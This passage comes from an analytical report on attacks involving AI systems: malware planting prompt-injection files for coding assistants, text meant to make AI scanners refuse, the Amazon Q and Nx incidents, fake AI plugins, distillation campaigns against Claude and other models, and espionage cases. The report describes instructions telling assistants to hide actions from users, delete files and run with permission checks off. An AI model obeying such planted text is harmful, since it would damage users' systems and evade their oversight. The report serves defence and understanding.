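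Waiting might not have helped with Trivy, because its old version labels pointed to new code. For such cases, the FBI advises developers to request code by its cryptographic fingerprint instead of its label. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code, so an attacker can't make the same fingerprint point to different code.

### Planted files and the coding assistant

DUSTMAKER also adds or changes files in the hidden folders where coding assistants look for project instructions. A legitimate file might list the tests the assistant should run. Developers seldom read these folders, and the assistants create many files there, so a new one attracts little attention.

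Planted files can work in two ways. Some contain settings that make the assistant or the editor run a program when a developer opens the project. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a model, because the tool is following its configuration. Other files contain instructions in ordinary English, which work only if the model reads and follows them. This is prompt injection, and it has a good chance of success because the assistant's makers designed the assistant to follow such files.

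Both kinds appeared in June, in attacks with malware called Miasma. On 5 June someone used a hijacked contributor's account to plant files in one of Microsoft's public projects. The files were written for Claude, Gemini, the AI code editor Cursor and Microsoft's own editor, and all led to the same malicious program. The security firm SafeDep said developers could safely download the project but not open it. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. An attack on the project's Python package in May had already compromised the same account, so the clean-up had apparently left it exposed.

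The FBI attributes the Miasma malware to TeamPCP, but Pluto Security attributes it to a separate group, mainly because Miasma's operators published their code with a note presenting it as a response to TeamPCP's release. Pluto's view seems more likely. The note could be false, but TeamPCP had put its name to the first release and had no clear reason to pose as its own imitator. Miasma's code lists 13 coding tools as targets, and the instructions it plants include some for the assistant to hide its actions from the user.

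An editor or assistant that asks permission before running anything in an unfamiliar project will stop attacks that run automatically, unless the developer approves every request out of habit. A company can also require a second person to check changes to these folders, as it would for changes to the program itself. If the assistant runs in an isolated environment with no keys in it, a successful attack gives the attacker much less.

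Conventional scanners look for patterns from known malware, and Google Cloud reports that they often miss malicious settings and instruction files because these are correctly written. Google recommends having an AI model read the files and judge what they would do. Google owns the service it recommends, but its reasoning is sound because the danger lies in what the instructions mean.

An attacker then has a reason to interfere with the scanning model. DUSTMAKER reportedly also carries text meant to make AI-based scanners refuse to examine its code. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Google's findings describes the other two techniques but doesn't mention this one, so this claim warrants only low confidence. The technique could work because a scanning model has its own safety rules and may decline the whole task if the file contains material it isn't allowed to discuss. A badly designed scanner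 would then record no finding and let the malware through.

Legitimate code rarely makes an AI scanner refuse to analyze it, so a person should review any file that triggers a refusal. Running the package in an isolated test environment and watching what it does also helps, because text written for a model does not alter a record of network connections.

### Two earlier attacks: Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025 an intruder tampered with the extension that runs Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, in the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon found that a token in its build configuration had more permissions than it should have. The intruder used the token to add instructions to the extension's public code telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then sent the altered code to users in an official release.

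The attack failed at the last step. Amazon said an error in the code had kept it from running and no customer's system had changed. Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version. The extension had nearly a million installations, but that figure is an upper limit on how many people the attack could have reached and doesn't measure harm.

The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security, and claimed to have made the code defective on purpose. Outsiders can't verify this, and the error could equally have been a vandal's mistake that they preferred not to admit. Deleting strangers' files earns no money, so notoriety or protest is a more plausible motive than financial gain.

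A month later, on 26 August 2025, an attacker compromised Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. This incident is separate from the 2026 attack on Nx's editor extension. The attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks, much as someone later did with Trivy, and stole a token for publishing to npm. The malicious packages were available for about five hours.

Once installed, the malware searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q on the machine, it started the assistant with permission checks switched off and prompted it to search for valuable files. This saved the attacker some programming and made a trusted tool do the searching. But the method was unreliable because models can refuse such requests, as some reportedly did.

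The malware then posted what it had collected in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where anyone could copy it. This meant that the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data. The security firm GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 different secrets in the repositories. The search for wallets suggests that the attacker wanted money.

News reports sometimes credit TeamPCP with the Nx attack and with the original Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in September 2025. Eriksen, quoted by Help Net Security, sees no sign that TeamPCP was behind either. The confusion probably arose because TeamPCP later copied the worm. He says nobody knows who carried out the 2025 attacks. A profile of the Nx attacker can therefore describe the method and damage in detail but can't identify who was responsible.

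The three cases also differ in what developers could have done to protect themselves. Amazon Q users had installed an official update, and only delaying it would have protected them. Nx users could have kept valuable keys off their machines. DUSTMAKER's planted files may reach a developer who never installed the infected package, because a colleague's machine can add them to a shared project.

### Fake assistants and plugins

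An attacker can publish a new malicious tool for developers to install instead of breaking into a trusted project. Enterprise Security Tech's *Malicious AI Coding Plugins Hit JetBrains Marketplace, Stealing API Keys From Developers* describes 15 plugins that Aikido found in the official store for JetBrains' programming tools. They posed as coding assistants based on DeepSeek and other models. When a user entered an API key, the plugin sent a copy to the attacker.

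This deception works well because a legitimate plugin would also require the key, so the user has no reason to be suspicious until the bill arrives. Giving each plugin its own key with a low spending limit caps the loss and shows which plugin leaked the key, though it doesn't prevent the theft.

Some harmful extensions work as advertised. Koi's *MaliciousCorgi* reports two AI extensions for Visual Studio Code that answered programming questions properly while leaking their users' code. Together they had 1.5 million installations. Koi's headline gives this figure as 1.5 million developers, which is probably too high because one person can install both extensions or use one on several machines. Good reviews don't protect against this method, because satisfied users can't see the leak.

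Other thieves imitate the software's download page. EclecticIQ, a security firm, found a campaign in March 2026 that pushed fake installation sites for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI above the real ones in search results. Visitors with Windows computers got a program that stole their credentials and let the attacker run further commands. Developers can avoid this attack by going directly to the maker's site instead of searching for it.

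Attackers can exploit add-ons for AI agents in a similar way. OpenClaw, an agent that can operate its user's computer, has a public marketplace for "skills", which extend what it can do. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, reported malicious packages posing as skills. VirusTotal now scans every skill published on the marketplace. A malicious skill is more dangerous than a malicious chat plugin because the agent already has permission to run programs and read files.

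The fake plugins and sites show less skill than TeamPCP's attacks. Their makers had to write a program that looked useful and get it past a store's checks or to the top of a search page. The makers are unidentified, but they presumably wanted money, given what they stole.

### Did these attackers need to understand AI?

These attackers mostly needed ordinary intrusion skills. TeamPCP, the Nx attacker and the intruder at Amazon all relied on badly protected tokens or faulty build systems, which attackers would exploit in the same way if language models did not exist. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly described such attacks as "traditional supply chain tactics".

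The attackers knew what an experienced user knows about AI: where coding assistants keep their settings, how to switch off permission checks, and how to phrase a request that a model might obey. The product manuals explain the first two. None of these cases required training a model or understanding its parameters.

Opinions of TeamPCP's skill vary widely. The Australian police call the syndicate sophisticated and allege that it developed its own malware. Eriksen calls the group "not especially sophisticated" and says its strength was turning public research and other people's malware into working attacks very quickly. Pluto Security's chronology supports parts of both views. It records a new or improved technique in almost every wave, including a worm that received commands through a blockchain, so there was no single server to shut down. But some of the code came from elsewhere. "Advanced"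 seems about the right rating for the group on the STIX scale.

The group's resources are harder to judge, because the FBI would not say how many people it suspects. A few people working for several months would fall between RAND's OC2 and OC3. Stolen credentials mattered more than skill or money, because each one gave the group access it could not have bought.

Eriksen also argues that language models let people go from reading about a technique to using it at scale more quickly. In his view, people can therefore run large operations before they have learned to be careful, which would explain why a group able to break into GitHub had a spokesman who reused nicknames that led to his name. This is plausible, but Eriksen does not measure how much TeamPCP relied on models. The chronology does describe the account that searched GitHub for vulnerable projects in February as an AI agent.

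The skill required for these attacks has fallen since then. Miasma appeared within three weeks of TeamPCP releasing its code, and Miasma's operators then published their own version. Someone who starts from either version needs only "intermediate" skill to repeat the attacks, and the code remained in circulation after the arrests in Australia.

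## Who copies models by questioning them, and is that an attack?

Some buyers of illicit access to a model want its answers in bulk to train a competing model. The companies accused of this are mostly well known and have their own products and customers. Much of what they do would be ordinary research if the model's owner had agreed to it.

### How to train a copy

Suppose a software company wants a small, cheap model that sorts insurance claims by urgency. It collects 50,000 sample letters and sends each one to a large model, the teacher, asking for a rating and the reasons for it. It discards any answers that look wrong, then trains a smaller model, the student, on the remaining pairs of letters and answers. Training gradually adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answer to each letter more probable. With enough varied examples, the student will also rate new letters sensibly.

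A teacher can also write practice tasks or mark the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude as the grader. A student trained this way won't necessarily sound like Claude, so comparing the two models' answers might not reveal the teacher.

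Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers, and Google sells a service for doing it. Forbidden distillation uses the same technique without the consent of the original model's owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts distilling Gemini without permission as a breach of Google's terms of service. Anthropic reserves the word "illicit" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Google's definition has no minimum size, so it could cover a doctoral student who trains a small model on a few thousand of Gemini's answers.

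### What the student learns

The student model learns only what the examples show. If they all concern insurance claims, it will be good at claims but may be poor at everything else. It also learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone, because the solution shows the steps. Distillers therefore try hard to get a model's full reasoning instead of the summary that customers see.

The student never receives the teacher's parameters, code or training data. *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*, a press article, compares the process to working out a chef's recipes by ordering every dish on the menu. Anyone who wants the model files themselves has to break into the developer's network, the kind of operation spies carry out.

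A distilled model is also likely to lack the original's safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples include refusals, but a company collecting programming answers has no reason to include any. The company can still add its own safety training. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic gives no measurements with the claim.

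### The accusations

In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, one of several such attempts to copy models. Google says the attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world, but it has not named any of them. Android Authority reports that Google blocked the accounts involved.

In a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Reuters' report on the letter, carried by The News, also quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI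 thinks Chinese developers have moved beyond copying reasoning and now combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement learning. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI has never explained its accusations in as much detail as Anthropic has.

Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarises that letter. The September report covers seven Chinese companies.

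| Published in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | Collected step-by-step reasoning and used Claude as a grader |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | Targeted coding, tool use and computer vision |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Targeted coding and tool use |
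| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | Used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, to train the Qwen models |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Much the same as Moonshot |
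| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted and cleaned reasoning to train its GLM models |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| September | SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| September | MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Ran an access service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

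The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The larger one could reflect a bigger campaign or better detection. News coverage tends to name DeepSeek first, although the company accounted for less than one percent of the exchanges in February.

The number of exchanges is a poor basis for comparing companies because it measures traffic and is only weak evidence of how much a student model learned. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were requests to tidy up text it had already extracted, and some of Moonshot's were questions from its own customers. A coding assistant can produce hundreds of exchanges in one task, while a single well-chosen question might yield a useful example.

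Some methods in the September report go well beyond asking questions. Claude returns a short reference instead of its full reasoning, and Anthropic's servers use that reference to find the full text when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

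Anthropic alleges that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic says the requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used its models in coding tools such as Claude Code. The companies could give those customers better answers and keep the exchanges as training data.

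Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of a new model to collect conversations to replay through Claude. Its evidence is that most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. This timing fits the suspicion, but Xiaomi might also have planned an ordinary trial and found a use for the data afterwards, so the allegation about its intent deserves only low confidence.

### The American government's case

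On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he thought they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. The memo came out a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Writers at Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would deter Chinese labs. They seem to have been right, since Anthropic's figures indicate that Alibaba's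 campaign continued for months afterwards.

The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's September report lists the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

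This agreement makes both accounts somewhat more credible, but less so than if the agencies had clearly gathered their own evidence. American developers had been sharing their findings with the authorities for months, so both accounts may depend partly on the same data.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both models by January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so Moonshot would have had no access restriction to evade. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved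 its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

The agencies also count some ordinary use as part of the campaigns. They say MiniMax's staff used Claude Code to write and check the company's own software. This use breaks Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it isn't copying the model.

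Their boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. To find out, someone would have to train one of these models without the copied data and compare the results.

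The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The answers themselves were probably cheap to buy. At four cents per call, the average in the two cases of stolen keys that Wiz followed, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February post would have cost about $6,000. The total may be higher, because DeepSeek allegedly distilled other models too and Anthropic may have missed much of the traffic. Even so, the larger hidden cost would be the research American companies had paid for to make those models good enough to copy.

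### A profile of the distiller

The named companies fit the STIX type "competitor". They want to build a good model sooner and for less money. Unlike a key thief, a distiller needs specialists in training models and a lot of its own computing power, because the answers it collects are of little use until it trains a model on them.

The skill required depends on the method. Saving the answers a model gives a paying customer takes a short script, which is "minimal" or "intermediate" on the STIX scale. Finding a way to recover hidden reasoning from a reference is closer to "expert", because it requires discovering a weakness the provider did not know about.

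Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $6 million at four cents each. That is within the budget of RAND's level OC4, although RAND did not design its scale for this kind of access. The companies may have paid much less because, according to the agencies, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

Labs usually get access through resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". Like the LLM mixers in Google's study, these resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen API keys. Anthropic saw one network manage more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A lab that buys from such a network, like a mixer's subscriber, may never handle a stolen key itself. MiniMax would be more culpable if, as Anthropic alleges, it set up its own network and hid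 the connection.

All the companies that Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies have named are Chinese, while Google describes distillers all over the world. This may be because Chinese companies distill models on a much larger scale, or because they are easier to accuse. Any use of Claude by a Chinese lab already breaks Anthropic's rules, whereas an American start-up distilling Claude would look like a legitimate customer.

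### How can a provider tell a distiller from a heavy customer?

A single request rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which many honest customers might send. The company becomes suspicious when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same ability.

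The pace of a single account may also look normal. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every hundred seconds, which a coding assistant can easily reach. Activity that continues all night is a better clue. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum use and sudden changes in identifying data.

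These signs could also come from an insurer that runs its claims backlog through a model every night, using one template and several accounts. Laboratories that test models also send long series of similar questions. A provider that looks only at traffic will sometimes suspect such customers of copying its model.

Naming the company behind the accounts requires more evidence. In February Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. That is good evidence of who was using Claude but weaker evidence of why, because researchers at an AI company also use models for ordinary programming.

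The case against MiniMax depended partly on timing. Anthropic matched the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans and saw nearly half of it move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Many customers switch to new models quickly, so the switch proves little by itself. The match with the product plans is more informative. Anthropic also says it observed the campaign before MiniMax released the model that MiniMax was training.

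When companies share a reseller, investigators are more likely to attribute traffic to the wrong one. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an unrelated case, Anthropic found that what looked like one user was a reseller serving more than a dozen customers. An investigator who attributes a whole pool to its biggest user will overstate that company's share. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it divided the traffic.

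A wrong suspicion can hurt an honest customer without the customer knowing. The agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and Help Net Security reports that providers can send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The insurer would then pay for the best model and get a worse one. The agencies say distillers already test answers for this kind of tampering. Ordinary customers probably don't, so silent degradation may work better on them than on distillers.

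Asking a suspicious customer to prove its identity is fairer, because an honest company can clear itself. Anthropic does this in some cases and bans accounts that fail. But the request also warns a distiller, who can move to another account. Hiding or summarising the model's reasoning applies to everyone, so the provider doesn't have to decide whom to suspect, but honest customers who wanted to check the reasoning lose it too.

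Providers' defences may partly shift copying to other companies' models. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese developers were turning to Gemini because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to copy. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google was banning suspicious accounts but had not commented publicly.

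### Is it theft?

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft. When a customer has paid for the answers, distillation is better described as breaking a promise about how to use them, because the provider still has its model and has received the price it asked.

Providers rely heavily on contract law. Google's and Anthropic's first complaint is that distillers violate their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if SenseTime bought its transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges, it may have had no agreement with Anthropic for those exchanges.

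Other legal claims depend on what the distiller took. Copyright in the model's answers is doubtful in the United States, where the law generally requires a human author. Trade secret law fits the model's hidden reasoning better, since providers try to keep it secret. It usually allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, but it doesn't protect someone who gained access by deception.

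By the test used earlier, an attack means overcoming or taking something that belongs to the system's owner. A customer that pays under its own name and saves the visible answers does neither. A company that recovers hidden reasoning has overcome a safeguard, and one that knowingly uses stolen keys or cards has taken somebody's money. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden reasoning, which would be an attack by this test. SenseTime's alleged purchase is closer to handling goods of doubtful origin.

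Critics reply that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. According to Fortune (2026), the company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. This doesn't excuse distillers, but it does make it hard for an AI company to argue that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself.

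An AI company could answer that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while a language model does not replace a novel. Some authors would dispute the second claim. The stronger complaint in both disputes is about how the copier got the material. The authors objected to pirated copies, and Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts. A company can condemn fraudulent accounts without claiming that all training on other people's text is wrong.

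The accusers also have something to gain. Cheap Chinese models compete with theirs, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. In its February post, Anthropic uses the accusations to defend those restrictions. It argues that Chinese successes don't prove the chip controls have failed, because those successes depend in significant part on copied capabilities. It also argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips anyway. Training a student model does need them, but sending questions to Claude takes hardly any hardware. As Anthropic acknowledges, distillation also weakens the controls if it lets a lab manage with fewer chips.

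Anthropic has an interest in its accusation being believed, which is a reason to ask for evidence, and it has offered more than anyone else. Its claims about accounts and traffic are specific enough for the accused to challenge. Its claims about how much the copying helped are vaguer, though these are the claims that support its policy.

The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and none of the three labs accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the June letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and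 describes distillation as a common technique. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but Tian's point does not explain the fake accounts. He is also hardly neutral, since Anthropic accused his former employer three months later.

Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve R1. This is not an admission of copying other models, because "external data" could refer to ordinary web pages or to answers from other models.

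### What harm has it done?

No provider has published an estimate of lost sales. In its June letter, Anthropic said that the attacks turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for rivals. That is roughly what the whole industry spent, and a copy that falls short of the original can't have captured the full value of that investment. Anthropic also predicted that distillation would help China reach advanced hacking capabilities sooner, which may prove true.

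Owners of stolen keys and cards lose money when a transfer station uses them. Nobody has said how much of the distillation traffic ran on stolen accounts and how much on paid subscriptions. The provider earned some revenue from any paid subscriptions used to copy its model, though perhaps less than the computing cost.

Missing safeguards pose a real risk, but it is hard to tell how much of that risk comes from copying. The skilled criminals in Bitsight's study were turning to GLM and DeepSeek models. Zhipu allegedly tried to copy American models' hacking skills before it released GLM 5.3, and switched to models it considered less well guarded when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Nobody has shown that a particular crime depended on something the GLM or DeepSeek models learned from Claude or GPT. Criminals can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model whose developer didn't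 copy another model.

Google wrote in February that distillation does not usually endanger ordinary users. The September allegations describe an exception affecting the copying companies' own users. Requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. One Moonshot customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed working passwords from several firms. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were going to an American company.

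## Do spies and extortionists go after AI itself?

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not observed any direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, most of which work for states. It suggested one possible reason is that stealing a company's technology used to require breaking into its network, but anyone can query a model sold as a service, and distillers do so to copy it.

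Google's statement covers only 2025, groups it already tracked, and attacks it could see. Google also seems to leave deception out of "direct attacks". The same report describes how the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher testing a hacking tool to get Gemini to analyse ways into specific American targets. Google counts this as misuse. Under the test used earlier, persuading a model to bypass its safeguards is an attack on it, so APT31's deception would qualify if it worked. Requests from another Chinese group, UNC795, triggered Gemini's safety systems, and Gemini refused to build what the group wanted.

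### UNC6508 and the research hospitals

In late 2025, Google discovered UNC6508, a group it links to China. The group did not overlap with any other publicly known group. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* reports that UNC6508 targeted clinics, academic medical centres and US military health institutions. It was active at one medical research university from September 2023 until November 2025.

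The group entered through servers running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google does not know exactly how, though it saw the group looking for old versions with known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026), the group then searched the server for passwords and, three months later, hid malware called INFINITERED in REDCap's own files. One part of the malware recorded the passwords of people who logged in, and another let the group run commands. A third part added malicious code to each new version of REDCap, so updating the program did not remove the malware.

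More than a year after the break-in, UNC6508 used stolen passwords to reach an administrator's account and created a rule in the email system. Organisations use such rules to catch messages that break their policies, for example by including credit card numbers. This one, misspelled "Patroit", forwarded messages containing certain words to a Gmail account. It needed no malware on anyone's computer, and it would have kept copying a researcher's mail even after she changed her password. An administrator can find this kind of theft by checking every rule that sends mail outside the organisation.

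The search terms are the best evidence of what the group wanted. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that there were nearly 150. A Google analyst interviewed by Lyons (2026) in *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks* said that defence made up a large part of the list. SecurityWeek reports that the list also covered AI, drones, naval assets, diplomatic bodies and research on offensive hacking. Several terms were misspelled, so Google thinks someone maintained the list by hand.

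Google attributes the campaign to UNC6508 "with high confidence", as quoted in *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks* (Paganini, 2026). That confidence applies to whether the intrusions belong to the cluster, not to whether the cluster works for the Chinese government. The published evidence for the government link is mostly that the search terms match China's interests, but many governments would like to read about American military strategy. A more specific clue is that searches for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, coincided with an outbreak in China's Guangdong province in July 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Medium to high confidence in the Chinese link seems reasonable for an outsider. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to the report, and Beijing regularly denies hacking.

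Opinions differ on the group's skill. Patrick Whitsell, a Google engineer, called it "highly capable", while Paganini attributes its long stay more to the defenders' poor visibility than to the attackers' sophistication. Both can be true. The custom malware justifies at least "advanced" on the STIX scale. How the group got in is unknown, but if it used a flaw nobody else knew about, that could justify "expert". Whitsell told CyberScoop that some unconfirmed evidence pointed to several sub-teams. If he is right, UNC6508 probably belongs at RAND's OC4, the level of many leading state-sponsored groups.

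He also thinks the known victims are only a fraction of the total. The search terms support this, since someone interested only in hospitals would be unlikely to search for so many military subjects. But they don't prove that the group broke into any defence company, because a medical university with military partners would have some of those words in its own mail.

### How interested was UNC6508 in AI?

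In June, reports on UNC6508 mentioned AI as one subject among many. But Infosecurity Magazine, summarising Google's September report, wrote that the group "specifically targets proprietary AI research" in academic, medical and military institutions. Google may have learned more over the summer, or it may have stressed the part of an old case that suited a report about AI.

The AI that UNC6508 wanted may not have been generative. Whitsell's examples of the advanced technology it sought were autonomous defence systems and uncrewed vehicles. A drone's navigation software is AI, but it has little in common with a chatbot. No public account names a model, dataset or research paper that the group stole. The evidence supports high confidence that the group wanted AI research, because AI was among the subjects it targeted, but only low confidence that AI was its main aim.

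In its September report, Google also linked UNC6508 to open-weight models running inside hacked cloud accounts. Techzine, cited earlier, reported that the group ran them, but Google only suspects this, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026). Someone installed and queried the models on the victims' machines, so only the victims could have noticed.

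This is LLMjacking as defined earlier, because the victim supplies the hardware. The purpose seems to have been different from Jet Night's. A spy who had been collecting other people's email for months might want a model to sort and translate it without sending it to an American company, but this is a guess, because Google has not said what the models did.

Research institutions are good places to hide such a model, since their scientists already rent a lot of computing power. Ticong suggests tracing every unexplained graphics processor to an approved project and a named person. She also advises revoking the intruder's access before deleting the model, so that the intruder can't install it again.

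None of this contradicts Google's February statement. UNC6508 stole from hospitals and universities, not from the developers of frontier models, and an open-weight model that a spy installs for himself is a tool rather than a target. Timing doesn't explain why the statement left out this campaign, because most of it took place before the end of 2025 and Google had found the group by then. Google evidently did not count the theft of AI research as a direct attack on an AI product. That wording is defensible, but readers would have been wrong to conclude from it that state-backed spies were leaving AI alone.

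### The engineer with a valid login

A spy doesn't need to hack in if an insider already has access. Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

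The files described the chips, networks and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. Ding did not take a finished model, but the plans may be worth more to a company that wants to build its own, since a model goes out of date quickly and a good way of connecting thousands of chips remains useful for the next one. A thief would still have to manufacture the chips, so using the plans would take a lot of money and skilled engineers.

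Prosecutors said Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to his own account. This avoided immediate detection. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China, which made Ding appear to be at work.

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each trade secret count. This is the most firmly established case of AI theft discussed here, because a jury heard both the prosecution and the defence.

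The word "espionage" can mislead in a profile, however. The American offence requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government recruited him or asked for the files. Ding was building a business, so personal gain is a well-supported motive. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities. A profile should record the benefit to China without assuming that Chinese intelligence directed him.

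Ding's case is another reason to list skill and access separately. Copying text into a notes program takes "minimal" skill on the STIX scale, but UNC6508 would probably have needed months of work to reach the same documents. Stronger network security would not have stopped Ding. Google could have limited which files each engineer could open, or looked for large uploads to personal accounts, though looking for uploads catches a thief only after the copying has begun.

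### Extortion over stolen models and prompts

Extortionists want many of the same files as spies, but they don't need to understand them. Backups don't help the victim, who still has the data and is paying to keep it from being released.

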